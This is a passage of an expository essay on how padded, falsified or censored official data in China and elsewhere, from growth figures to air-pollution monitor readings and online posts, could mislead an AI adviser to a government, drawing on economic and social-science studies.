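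Differences in incentives provide a third kind of evidence. If officials about to retire gain nothing from a good figure, their reports can serve as a baseline. If their counties report 3 percent growth while otherwise similar counties report 5, the estimated padding is 2 points. Martinez used the same logic to compare countries before and after they lost access to aid. But the incentive may also affect real growth, because an official with no prospect of promotion may do less for the economy.

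### A satellite model can learn the padding too

As with the earlier harvest estimates, a satellite model that engineers train on padded figures will reproduce the padding. Suppose they use light at night to estimate economic growth. Light growth of 10 percent really accompanies economic growth of 3 percent, but the engineers train the model on official figures from counties that follow the 80 percent rule. A county whose light grew by 10 percent reported growth of 5.4 percent, and one whose light didn't change reported 4.8. The model learns that

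predicted growth = 4.8 + 0.06 × light growth.

The model will now estimate that a county with no new light grew by 4.8 percent, even though nobody has altered the satellite images and even if the county's officials filed no report that year.

*Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) avoids part of this problem by training on a different official figure. It estimates the relation between light and GDP from China's national statistics, which go through a different reporting process from local ones, and applies it to prefectures, the level of government between a county and a province. From 2011 to 2019, official local GDP exceeded the predictions by about 2.3 percentage points on average. If the national figures are too high, the predictions are also too high, and the true local exaggeration is larger than 2.3 points.

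Better algorithms don't help when the official series is the only benchmark, because a closer fit may only reproduce any manipulation in that series more closely. *Temporal Disaggregation of GDP* (2025) tests machine learning methods that break GDP down into shorter periods, using data from China, Germany, Britain and the United States. It can compare the British results with an official monthly series and the American ones with independent monthly estimates. For China, it notes that other researchers have questioned the official data because of possible political manipulation, incomplete seasonal adjustment and mismatches between provincial and national totals.

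### Tests for invented numbers

Even if an adviser can't recover the true figure, it may be able to tell that someone made up the reported one. The best-known test uses Benford's law, a pattern found in many collections of numbers, in which about 30 percent of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. The pattern arises because a sum of money growing at a steady rate has to double to get from 100 to 200 but has to grow only 11 percent to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer with 1 as its first digit. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly.

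The test works only on numbers that range widely in size, such as firms' sales. Growth rates between 4 and 7 percent won't follow the law even if they are accurate. The test also misses the simplest kind of padding. If officials multiply every firm's sales by 1.05, the first digits still follow the law.

Other tests look for figures that are too smooth or too convenient. Under the 80 percent rule, actual growth that swings between 1 and 5 percent is reported as 5.0 to 5.8 percent, which would look odd beside large swings in electricity use. If 70 counties report growth just above a target and only five report growth just below it, some of the 70 have probably adjusted their figures, though others may have reached the target honestly by borrowing money at the end of the year.

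Chinese agencies began building such tests into software in 2025 and 2026. In January 2026, the Communist Party's top anti-corruption body endorsed wider use of technology in its work, as Yang Zekun (2026) reported in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*. In May, the newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics (2026) described a system that discipline staff in Gansu province had developed to scan raw survey data. It applies Benford's law, checks for unusual changes over time, and searches for survey sites whose data are suspiciously alike. Discipline staff pass its warnings to statisticians, who investigate. The system was still entering trial use, so there was no record yet of how many falsifications it had caught.

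Other teams at the bureau use language models to check individual records. In Taizhou, interviewers add more than 500 notes a month to an employment survey. Zhang (2026) explains that the team uses one prompt to extract the facts from each note, for example that someone is resting after an injury, and a second to check whether those facts contradict the employment status on the form. In Qingdao, a model reads the receipts and bills that households upload, according to Chen Ran (2026). These checks should catch many honest mistakes but are less useful against someone who lies consistently.

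The anti-corruption agencies have published more results. In an October 2026 article translated by Cowhig, Lü Jingsheng, an advocate of using AI against corruption, reports that inspectors in the city of Jingmen built 43 data models. The models flagged more than 3,900 suspicious entries, from which the inspectors obtained 85 leads, which are only reasons to investigate. That is about one lead for every 46 entries.

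Lü also describes a nursing home in Yuechi county, Sichuan. Software flagged its spending on each very poor resident as 20 percent above the county average, and investigators found that the deputy director had invented nursing subsidies. If staff at every home in the county had invented the same subsidies, the average would have risen too, and no home would have stood out.

### How officials learn the rules

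A detector changes what officials do once they know how it works. Suppose software flags any county whose reported growth exceeds its growth in electricity use by more than 3 points. An official whose county grew by 2 percent, with electricity use also up by 2 percent, can report 5 percent without being flagged. The rule limits how much he can exaggerate, which is useful, but he also learns from it how much exaggeration will go undetected.

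The people being checked often need to know the rules for legitimate reasons. In Huize, a county in Yunnan province that raises many pigs, the statistics team copied the checking formulas from the central data platform into a program that lets local survey assistants correct mistakes before they submit their data. The National Bureau of Statistics reports that the data then pass the platform's checks with "zero errors". A dishonest assistant could use the same program to try out false numbers until they passed. As a safeguard, each month county staff visit every surveyed household in some areas and compare the records with the animals, the feed and the farmer's account.

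Pressure to clear warnings can have a similar effect. In Jiangxi province, a pilot program covering 27 counties scores the quality of household survey data and issues red warnings, which local staff must resolve one by one. According to Liu (2026), the system also charts how quickly the number of red warnings falls. Staff can reduce the number by revisiting a household or by editing an entry until the warning disappears, and the chart does not distinguish between the two.

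Statistical software can produce a convenient result without changing anyone's answers. Each household in a survey has a weight, which reflects how many similar households it represents. Statisticians routinely adjust the weights so that the sample matches known facts, such as the share of people who live in the countryside. In Yongcheng, a city in Henan province, the survey team wrote a program that also lets the user enter a target for average disposable income. The program adjusts some of the weights until the average is as close to the target as possible.

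Suppose half of the households in a survey earn 20,000 yuan per person and half earn 40,000. With equal weights, the average is 30,000. If the user enters a target of 32,000, the program can reach it by giving the richer half 60 percent of the weight. Every household's answer is still true, so a test for invented numbers, like the one in Gansu, would not detect the change.

The National Bureau of Statistics presents the Yongcheng program as a time-saver that cuts the work by up to 90 percent, but doesn't explain where the income target comes from. If the target is a reliable figure from a larger survey, the adjustment may be sound. If it is the figure that local leaders want, the survey no longer measures income, and an AI adviser trained on its results would learn what those leaders want reported.

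Physical monitoring has the same weakness when it measures something only loosely related to the result. *Moscow's Snow Cleanup Has Some Flaws*, an article in The Moscow Times, describes tractors that circled a courtyard without the brushes they needed to clear snow. The drivers told a city councilman that they were following their boss's orders. GPS data would have made it look as if the tractors had done a full day's work.

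Officials find it harder to adapt when a government keeps some rules secret, changes them often or sends inspectors to places chosen at random. Random visits are the most robust of these measures, because an official who knows the rule still can't predict whether an inspector will come.

### Paperwork made with AI

Generative AI makes it easier to write a false report that looks genuine. In August 2026, the Henan branch of the China Democratic League, one of the minor parties the Communist Party allows, complained about the public opinion reports its local branches had sent in. The Paper's *民盟河南省委会通报：收到的一些社情民意信息存在明显AI生成痕迹* (2026) says the provincial office received 261 reports in July and accepted 97. Some showed clear signs of AI generation and contained invented cases and data. The office blamed AI "hallucination", the tendency of language models to make things up, and local branches that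 had forwarded the reports without checking them.

So the local branches may not have meant to deceive anyone. But Chinese leaders learn what the public wants partly from such reports, and an invented complaint misleads them whatever its author intended. Beijing Youth Daily's *社情民意信息岂能由AI生成？* (2026) blames quotas. It argues that some offices care more about the number of reports they submit than their content, so staff type a few keywords into an AI tool instead of talking to residents.

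Fabricated reports used to leave clues because the people writing them took shortcuts. In late 2025, Chinese internet users noticed that the same few names appeared in unrelated official documents, and nicknamed them "the internet's five busiest people". China Daily reported that local governments blamed staff or outside contractors who had used false names to complete paperwork. An earlier South China Morning Post article, *China’s bureaucrats turn to AI, handwriting robots to cope with official paperwork*, describes officials who were caught because their reports were suspiciously uniform or had suddenly improved. A language model can give every document a different name and style, which would remove both clues and defeat a search for data that are too alike.

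Officials faked photographs before generative AI existed. The Moscow Times' *St. Petersburg City Officials Caught Trying to Fool Locals With Photoshop* reports that residents accused the city of using edited pictures as proof that it had repaired a footpath. More recently, a resident of Lviv, Ukraine, asked the city to prune a tree and received an AI-generated photograph of the finished work. The city reprimanded district staff, and the head of the district called it a mix-up, according to Sereda in *Staff at the Lviv District Administration have been given a reprimand*. No comparable case of AI-made inspection photographs in China appears to be publicly documented, though successful fakes would go undetected.

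A larger dispute arose in India over a national water conservation award to the district of Khandwa. ThePrint reported that a politician from the opposition Congress party accused officials of using AI to make two-foot pits look like wells. The officials deny this and say that a limited number of AI images appeared only on a separate educational website and played no part in the award, according to the AI Incident Database.

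Officials told The AIDEM that the district had uploaded about 129,000 photographs, which the water ministry checked remotely, and that central agencies had visited about 1 percent of the works. If those visits were random, an official who faked five wells would have a 5 percent chance of an inspector visiting at least one. With 50 fake wells the chance would be 39 percent, and with 200 it would be 87 percent. Random visits to a small share of sites can therefore deter large-scale fraud, even if AI makes every photograph convincing.

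### Whether language models discount official figures

Unlike the simple models above, a language model may have been trained on economists' research showing that officials pad their figures. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested whether current models use this research when they advise a government. Several related experiments suggest that they often won't unless prompted.

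Models start with official data. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) had an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 estimate economic indicators before their publication and explain its estimates. Official statistical sources made up 62.1 percent of its citations. Most of the leading sources were American agencies, which are sensible to rely on. But the task rewards agreement with the official number. A model that correctly guessed that a government would inflate its growth figure would have to forecast the inflated figure to score well.

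Models also give more weight to governments than to individuals. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, then attributed each version to an invented source and measured how much this changed the models' answers. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less preferred source could reverse the preference. The agencies belonged to fictional places, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would treat a real government with a poor record. The models tested are also fairly old.

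The closest test of this question uses statistics that can't be true. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one version, an analyst used a sample of 2,400 customers to estimate that 75 percent would stay with a company, with a margin of error of 0.03 points. The real margin for a sample that size is about 1.7 points. When the researchers showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, nearly all the reviews identified the problem.

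The impossible margin hardly hurt the analyst's credibility when he was one of four sources. Across all the scenarios, impossible statistics added about 74 percent as much influence as valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that "something seems off" about an analyst's figures, but still gave them significant weight. A false growth figure would usually be harder to catch, because growth of 5 percent is possible.

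Pradhan and Goley then told the models exactly which statistical checks to make. They conclude that this produced general scepticism instead of better judgement, since every model either discounted valid statistics along with the false ones or gave the false ones more weight. Their figures for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest Claude model, are somewhat more encouraging. On a scale from 0 (the model ignored the analyst) to 1 (it adopted his number), the checklist cut the influence of impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28, and that of valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.50. With Qwen 32B, a smaller model, the checklist increased the influence of both.

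A general warning may be even less useful to a ruler. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models judged how far to trust reports from people described in different ways. Telling one model that the reports "are not always accurate" lowered its average trust only from 0.83 to 0.77, but its refusals to judge rose from 13 to 37 percent for people described as white and from 34 to 72 percent for people described as Black. An adviser that reacted this way to a warning about county officials would leave the ruler with fewer estimates, and might treat some regions or ethnic groups worse than others. Changing the set-up so that the model could check how reliable a person was worked better, and audits give a government the same kind of check.

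Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily. They could simulate 100 counties whose officials hide 80 percent of any shortfall from the growth target, give a model the reports and ask it which counties need help. They could then add a few audited cases, or a note that promotions depend on the target, and see whether the advice improved. Because they would know every county's true growth, they could measure how much of the falsification the model had corrected.

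## Whether automatic sensors end falsification: air pollution in China

China's air pollution data provide an unusually good test of whether sensors can replace dishonest reports. In the 2000s, city governments collected their own readings and passed them to the central government. From 2012, monitors began sending readings to the central government automatically, and in 2016 private companies took over running them. Researchers can compare the figures from each period with satellite data and, in five cities, with readings from monitors at American diplomatic missions, neither of which city officials control.

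Most of the studies are about particulate matter, the tiny particles of dust, soot and chemicals that make up smog. PM10 means particles up to 10 micrometres wide, and PM2.5 means those up to 2.5 micrometres.

### Blue-sky days

From 2000, China's major cities published a daily air pollution index, and a day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day". According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, from 2003 a city needed 80 percent blue-sky days to qualify for a national environmental award, and 85 percent from 2007.

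Blue-sky days also counted in a yearly assessment of cities, which could affect officials' promotion. From 2006 to 2010, a city's score for air quality was

20 × (*p* − 30) / 55,

where *p* is the percentage of blue-sky days. Cities above 85 percent got the full 20 points, and those below 30 percent got none. A city with 80 percent scored 18.2, and about 18 more blue-sky days would have given it full marks. An index of 101 cost a city as much as one of 300, so officials who measured 103 had a strong reason to report 99. In Chengdu in 2007, 52 days fell just under the cutoff and none fell just over it, according to TIME's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*.

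*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) uses confidential daily data for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. Pollution depends partly on the weather, so days just below the limit should be about as common as days just above it. In about half the cities, the PM10 figures instead showed a sudden break at the limit. There was no such break for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted as blue.

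A city can also get under the limit honestly, by closing factories or banning cars for a few days. Ghanem and Zhang argue that this would produce more days below the limit but no sharp break at the limit itself, because nobody can control pollution that precisely. Suspicious reports were most common on clear days with little wind. A false low figure is more believable when visibility is good, and wind can't explain low pollution on a still day.

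This test detects cheating only near the cutoff. A city that reduced all its readings by a third would pass. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimated that officials had manipulated between 4 and 16.8 percent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year. If that had been the only problem, an AI adviser could still have used the data to estimate average pollution, since changing 103 to 99 on some days barely affects a yearly average.

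### What happened when reporting became automatic

Before automation, local environmental bureaus could leave out the most polluted hours or submit a lower number. Automation kept the same instruments for measuring PM10, but each station now sent hourly readings to the central government and the public at the same time, and software raised an alert when readings from nearby stations diverged.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found the exact date of the switch in 123 cities with 654 monitoring stations. The air doesn't suddenly get dirtier because a station starts sending its data to Beijing. If reported pollution jumps on that day, the likely reason is that officials had been reporting too little. In simplified form, the equation is

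*P* = *f*(*t*) + *βA* + weather + station effect + month effect + error.

*P* is the reported PM10 and *t* is the number of days since the switch. The trend, *f*(*t*), can have a different slope before and after the switch. *A* is 0 before the switch and 1 afterwards, so *β* measures the jump in reported PM10 at the switch. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It can be applied to each of the 654 stations, but these aren't 654 independent tests because all the stations in a city switched on the same day.

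The average jump was about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average reading after automation. Where the air contained 100 micrograms, cities had typically reported about 65. The increase lasted at least a year.

Greenstone and colleagues checked several other explanations. Cities could switch before their deadline, so some might have chosen a date that would hide the jump. But in the 84 cities that switched on the deadline, the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms. The new system also required at least 20 hours of readings a day instead of 12, but this change alone couldn't produce the jump. Satellite measurements of haze didn't jump, and neither did readings from the American monitors.

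Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the original results and got similar ones using more weather stations and more flexible equations. With different weather data, they found some sign of a jump in the satellite measurements for part of the sample, but it was too small to matter and didn't appear in the full sample.

Under-reporting varied widely among cities. Of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could study individually, 33 showed statistically clear under-reporting, and in 12 the estimated jump was more than 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to under-report more. A city with 150 micrograms that reported 70 would therefore have looked cleaner than a city that accurately reported 90.

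### False readings and unrepresentative ones

Automatic reporting prevents officials from changing a number after the sensor has recorded it, but they can still interfere with the sensor or the air around it. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the air samplers. Live data made reports harder to falsify, but it also helped these officials cheat without attracting attention. An app showed them their area's pollution level and ranking in real time, so they sometimes took the cotton out when the readings became too low to be believable and put it back when pollution rose.

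Another common trick was spraying water, which removes particles from the air. In Shaoyang, a city in Hunan province, the local government sent out two trucks with mist cannons, which normally control dust at places such as construction sites. Envirotech Online reports that the trucks sprayed mainly around two monitoring stations.

City governments also reduced pollution near the monitors by legitimate means. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data to compare areas near automated monitors with areas farther away. After automation, pollution near the monitors was 3.2 percent lower. A summary, *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, defines "near" as within 3 kilometres and reports that pollution across whole cities didn't fall by a statistically significant amount.

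The researchers found 121 government documents from 72 cities that mentioned specific measures near monitors, such as limits on coal or traffic. Satellites also detected heat from industrial activity less often near monitors. The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had falsified data before automation, which suggests that some officials switched from falsifying data to reducing pollution near monitors.

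Cotton in a sampler makes the reading false, and a second sensor beside it would reveal this. If a city closes a factory next to the station, the reading is accurate and the neighbours breathe cleaner air, but the station's readings no longer represent the air across the city. Spraying falls between these cases because the air entering the sensor is cleaner, but perhaps only within a few metres.

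Suppose a tenth of a city lies close to its monitors, and pollution there falls by 3.2 percent while the rest of the city stays the same. The monitors will show a fall of 3.2 percent, but the city's average will fall by only 0.32 percent. An inspector who tested every sensor would find nothing wrong. To discover the problem, the government would need satellite data or mobile monitors in places officials couldn't predict.

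There is also evidence that false readings continued after automation. *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* (Turiel and Kaufmann, 2021) compared hourly PM2.5 readings from government stations with those from American missions in five cities between January 2015 and June 2017. The two sources normally differ a little because they measure air in different places, so Turiel and Kaufmann estimated their usual relation and looked for hours that departed from it.

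These departures were more common than chance would predict. They were also more likely to show the government stations reading too low, especially when pollution was high. Turiel and Kaufmann conclude that falsification changed form, whereas earlier research had suggested that it stopped around 2013. The government now judged cities on average pollution rather than on whether they stayed under a blue-sky limit, so hiding a few very bad hours helped officials more. Some of the departures may still reflect real differences between neighbourhoods, which can grow when smog is heavy.

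Factories have adapted to automatic water monitoring in a similar way. In many Chinese rivers, a pollutant concentration above a set limit triggers an alarm, which leads to an inspection. Zhao and Yuan (2026), in *Pollution in the Rain*, studied 147 automatic stations from 2014 to 2019. Because heavy rain dilutes pollution, pollution levels fell after storms at stations with little industry upstream, but they rose at stations with many polluting firms upstream. The evidence suggests that firms stored untreated wastewater in tanks and released it when the extra river water would keep concentrations below the limit.

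Zhao and Yuan estimate that these releases totaled about 75,000 tons of pollution a year, enough to cancel 43 percent of the national reduction target for industry. The releases dropped sharply when central inspectors arrived but returned to their earlier level within a month. The sensors were accurate, and Zhao and Yuan found the pattern in the sensors' daily readings. A model with the same readings, rainfall records and a map of factories could find it too, but an alarm that responds only to a fixed limit will miss it.

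### How cities won over the companies that ran the monitors

The central government knew that city governments were interfering with the monitors, so it took control of the monitors from them. In late 2015 it invited companies to bid to run nearly all the national air quality stations. It divided the country's cities into 12 groups, and six companies won two each. They took over the stations during 2016.

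The government designed the tender to keep the companies independent. Each group contained cities from several provinces, which made it harder for a company to develop close ties with local officials. The environment ministry paid for running the stations, so the companies didn't depend on the cities for that money. But they could still sell other services to the cities they monitored, such as running additional stations in industrial zones.

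Fisman and colleagues collected 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus signed with the six companies between 2015 and 2018. They compared each city's dealings with the company that ran its monitors to its dealings with the other five. After the reform, the chance that a city signed a contract in a given quarter with the company that ran its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. These figures cover only city-company pairs that signed at least one contract during the period, but the result also held for all pairs.

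Fisman and colleagues found that the increase depended on whether the city's Communist Party secretary could still be promoted, which a preference for familiar companies would not by itself explain. Officials at this level must retire at 60 and be able to serve at least three years in a new post, so their chances of promotion drop sharply after 57. The increase came mainly from cities whose secretary would be 57 or younger at the National People's Congress in March 2018, when many promotions took place. Cities with older secretaries showed no such increase.

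After a city signed a contract with the company that monitored its air, its reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5 percent, depending on the measure. Satellite estimates of pollution within 10 kilometres of the stations showed no significant change. Fisman and colleagues interpret this as an unspoken deal in which the company got business and the city got better readings.

Reported pollution didn't fall before the contracts, as it would have if companies had lowered the readings first to win business. It didn't rise beforehand either, which is evidence against companies using high readings to pressure cities into paying them.

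Satellite estimates are less precise than ground monitors, so they could miss a clean-up close to the stations. But a more detailed set of satellite estimates gave the same result, and local governments' penalties don't suggest a clean-up either. After the contracts, the chance that a factory within 15 kilometres of a station received a penalty for air pollution fell by 2.2 percentage points a quarter compared with factories 30 to 45 kilometres away. Most of this gap arose because the chance rose by 1.8 points for the distant factories. It fell by only about 0.4 points for the nearby ones. The nearby factories were larger and more polluting on average, so the cities had shifted their attention to less important targets.

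Nobody has shown exactly how the readings fell. Fisman and colleagues think spraying is more likely than changing the numbers, because the stations sent their data automatically. Rain normally lowers pollution readings, but it lowered them less after a city had signed a contract, as would happen if someone was already wetting the air on dry days.

Their estimate of the damage is much less certain. Among cities that were initially more polluted, satellite-measured PM2.5 fell by 0.56 micrograms less in those that signed contracts with their monitors. Fisman and colleagues compare this with an earlier estimate that real-time monitoring had reduced PM2.5 by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms on average, and conclude that the deals undid 65 to 130 percent of the improvement in the cities that made them. A figure above 100 percent would mean that these cities ended up with worse air than if there had been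 no improvement.

The comparison may exaggerate the damage. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2020), the source of the earlier estimate, gives a similar range, 0.41 to 0.64 micrograms, as the effect of each additional monitor. The median city in its sample had three. If the 0.42 to 0.86 range is also per monitor, three monitors would have reduced PM2.5 by about 1.3 to 2.6 micrograms, and the deals would have undone roughly 22 to 43 percent of that. This wouldn't affect the finding that reported pollution fell after the contracts while satellite estimates stayed the same.

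### What monitoring achieved despite the cheating

Axbard and Deng studied 177 cities that got their first automatic monitors in 2015. They collected 55,000 records of action by local environmental bureaus, such as fines and orders to suspend production. After the monitors arrived, factories within 10 kilometres of one became 60 percent more likely to face action over air pollution, compared with factories farther away. Local governments also became stricter with the worst polluters.

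Unlike Yang, Lin and colleagues, Axbard and Deng found that pollution fell across whole cities. Each additional monitor reduced satellite-measured pollution by about 3 percent. To check that this wasn't because cleaner cities had chosen to install more monitors, they used national rules that set a minimum number of monitors based on city size. Cities just above a size cutoff had about 1.5 more monitors than cities just below it, and less pollution.

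The two findings may be compatible, because Yang, Lin and colleagues measured the effect of automating monitors, whereas Axbard and Deng compared cities with different numbers of them. Officials can get a good reading from a single monitor by cleaning up the neighbourhood around it, but they have to clean up more of the city if it has six monitors spread across it.

The monitors worked by strengthening officials' existing incentive to cut pollution in order to win promotion. Where the mayor was too old to expect promotion, the effects on pollution and enforcement were 50 to 100 percent smaller. The prospect of promotion therefore led officials both to reduce pollution and to falsify the evidence. A government that stopped using the readings to judge officials would probably get more accurate data but lose much of the benefit of collecting them.

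Axbard and Deng also present evidence that the private companies improved the data on average. After they took over, the relation between PM2.5 readings and satellite measurements became about 40 percent stronger. Some cities also had "background" monitors, usually in scenic areas, that the government didn't use to judge officials. Readings from these monitors already followed the satellite measurements more closely, and the takeover had no statistically clear effect on them. This is consistent with officials having tampered mainly with the monitors that affected their careers, though the estimates for the background monitors are imprecise.

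The takeover could have improved the data in most cities even if some later made deals with the companies monitoring them. In Fisman and colleagues' data, 39 percent of the cities that did business with any of the six companies had at least one contract with the company that monitored them.

Factories have their own monitors, which raise the same problem. In 2007 China's environment ministry required thousands of power plants to install continuous monitors on their chimneys and upload hourly data, according to I-Connect007. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that the central government now monitors more than 30,000 polluting plants in this way, and local governments monitor more than 200,000 others.

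Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) describes two cases of tampering in Hebei province. Police detained executives of a heating company that had altered its monitoring system to keep readings within the legal limit. A glass manufacturer had hired an unlicensed equipment maker to help change its nitrogen oxide readings.

Better checks can reduce this kind of fraud. *Monitoring by Monitoring* (2026), a study in the Journal of Policy Analysis and Management, examines a system China added to its chimney monitors to control the quality of their data. Manipulation fell and reported emissions rose, which suggests that factories had been hiding a lot of pollution. Emissions then declined, and the surrounding air became cleaner. The system would have seemed to make pollution worse if the government had judged it by its first results.

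Researchers are also studying a device that detects tampering with factory monitors. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, plants are randomly chosen to receive it, which will make it easier to tell whether the device itself changes their behavior.

### American monitors that stop on bad days

Local governments in democracies can manipulate pollution data too. In the United States, local governments issue alerts when they forecast high pollution. *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tests whether monitor readings were more likely to be missing on alert days.

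They first studied a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey. People suspected officials of switching it off during the "Bridgegate" traffic jam in 2013, and it recorded 33 percent less often on days with a pollution alert. They then examined more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found groups with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

Every reading from such a monitor can be accurate while the record is misleading. If a city has 30 alert days a year and its monitor normally records every day, a 33 percent reduction in readings on alert days leaves 20 of them recorded. A model that counts bad days will miss the other ten, and one that fills the gaps with the average of the remaining days will treat them as fairly clean. A better model would treat a missing reading on an alert day as a warning sign. That works only if the city issues alerts honestly, and a city that wanted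 to hide pollution could stop issuing them.

### What a model would learn from each set of data

Suppose the true PM10 level in a Chinese city stays at about 100 micrograms throughout these reforms. The table shows what the city would report if its officials behaved like the average in the studies above. The last two rows assume falls of 3.2 and 4 percent. The studies cover different cities and years, so the numbers are only illustrative.

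| Stage | Reported PM10 | What a model could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The city reports its own figures | 65 | The city doesn't need much help |
| Monitors report automatically | 100 | Pollution has risen by 54 percent |
| The city cleans up near the monitors | 97 | Air is improving across the whole city |
| The city gives its monitor a contract | 93 | Contracts with monitoring companies reduce pollution |

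A model trained on the first stage alone would inherit the officials' error. Training it on all four stages could be worse, because the biggest change in the data comes from the end of falsified reporting. China began its "war on pollution" in 2013, around the time many cities automated their monitors. Without information about the change in reporting, a model could attribute the rise in reported pollution to the campaign and recommend that the government abandon it.

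The last stage could also produce bad advice about enforcement. After the contracts, reported pollution fell while cities became less likely to penalise large factories near the monitors, relative to those farther away. A model could learn from this that the government can safely go easier on big polluters.

An adviser can correct some of these errors if it has a period of honest data. Greenstone and colleagues used readings from after automation to train a neural network to estimate PM10 from weather data and satellite measurements of haze. It explained 81 percent of the variation in those readings. For the years before automation, its estimates were on average 29 percent higher than the official figures. The correction assumes that the relation between PM10, haze and weather hadn't changed, and that the readings after automation were accurate. If officials were already spraying the sensors,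 the corrected figures are still too low.

Satellite data aren't always an independent check either. Fisman and colleagues chose not to use one detailed pollution map because a machine learning model had produced it partly from ground monitors' readings.

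## Whether online behaviour reveals what people hide

A government can check a city's pollution readings against satellite data, but no instrument measures what residents privately think of their government. An AI adviser has to infer their views from what they say and do, and much of both now happens online. Preference falsification hides both how many people dislike a ruler and how close they are to acting on it.

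Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, illustrates this with ten people. Each has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before that person joins. The thresholds, in percent, are

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100.

The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, so 10 percent are protesting, and nobody else will join at that level. Now suppose that one of the two people with a threshold of 20 quarrels with a corrupt policeman, and their threshold drops to 10. That person joins, raising the share of protesters to 20 percent, and then the other person with a threshold of 20 joins too. At 30 percent the next person joins, and so on until 90 percent are protesting and only the person with a threshold of 100 stays at home.

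The average threshold fell only from 47 to 46, so even a perfect survey of the average would have given little warning. A society in which one person has a threshold of 0 and the other nine have thresholds of 100 would also have one protester in ten, but a quarrel with a policeman would change nothing there. A model given only data on public behaviour couldn't distinguish this stable society from the one on the brink of revolution.

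Kuran (1989) argued that a regime most people privately hate can look unshakeable until a minor shock brings it down. Such collapses are possible but rare, and *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) examined this pattern using computer simulations of Kuran's model. Their rarity makes an AI adviser hard to test. If a country has one revolution in 50 years, a model that predicts calm every month will be right in 599 months out of 600.

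### How researchers measure hidden opinions

Survey researchers can estimate hidden opinions without asking anyone to admit to one. In a list experiment, they divide respondents at random into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I exercise every week", and each person says how many are true, but not which. The second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". If the first group's average is 2.1 and the second group's is 2.7, about 60 percent of people support the party. An answer of three doesn't reveal whether the person who gave it supports the party.

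In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used list experiments in two surveys. When asked directly, more than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the party. The list experiments put support between 50 and 70 percent. They conclude that people conceal their opposition because they fear repression.

Other studies also find that Chinese respondents exaggerate their support, but that a majority is sincere. Hickel's *Support for government in China* cites several list experiments that put trust in or support for the national leadership between 62 and 77 percent. Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List* reports that people both trust and fear the central government more than local government. But it found no evidence that a majority supported abolishing the presidential term limit when China did so. List experiments can therefore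 show a ruler that a policy is unpopular even if the government as a whole isn't.

In Russia, the political scientist Timothy Frye and colleagues found much less concealment than in China. Support for Vladimir Putin was 87 percent in direct questioning and roughly 80 percent in list experiments. An adviser that adjusted Russian polls by the gap found in China would make them less accurate.

The method can also understate support, because a longer list is harder to count. If one in ten people in the second group overlooks a statement, measured support falls by 10 points even though nobody has lied. Researchers can check for this by adding a harmless fifth statement that a known share of people should count.

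Fear can push the estimate in the opposite direction. Someone who agrees with none of the five statements would have to answer "zero", which reveals that they don't support the party, so they may answer "one" instead. Carter and colleagues treat their estimate of 50 to 70 percent as an upper bound on support.

List experiments also need many people. If answers typically vary by about one statement, a survey with 1,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about 9 points. Asking all 2,000 directly would give a margin of about 2 points. Reducing the list experiment's margin to 3 points would take about 17,000 people. A large state could survey that many people, but if it used its provincial offices, it would again depend on officials with an interest in the answer.

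### Yang's experiment with censored posts

Online posts are far more plentiful than survey answers, but the people who write them know that censors may be reading. Eddie Yang tested how much this damages an AI model. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company, which made the test close to what real censors do. Yang could then examine how well AI identified politically sensitive posts under different conditions.

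Yang's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that accuracy fell as existing censorship and repression increased, and fell further during crises, when people revealed what they really thought. A later conference version reports the same pattern. Adding more Weibo posts barely improved accuracy, but it helped to add Chinese-language Twitter posts on similar subjects, which Chinese censors couldn't delete.

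More data from a censored platform may not help. Suppose 50 of every 100,000 posts are openly angry, and all 50 are about potholes. A million posts will then contain 500 complaints about potholes but still no calls for the leader to resign, while even a small set of Twitter posts could include some. If such calls spread in a crisis, a model trained on the censored posts will have had no examples of them.

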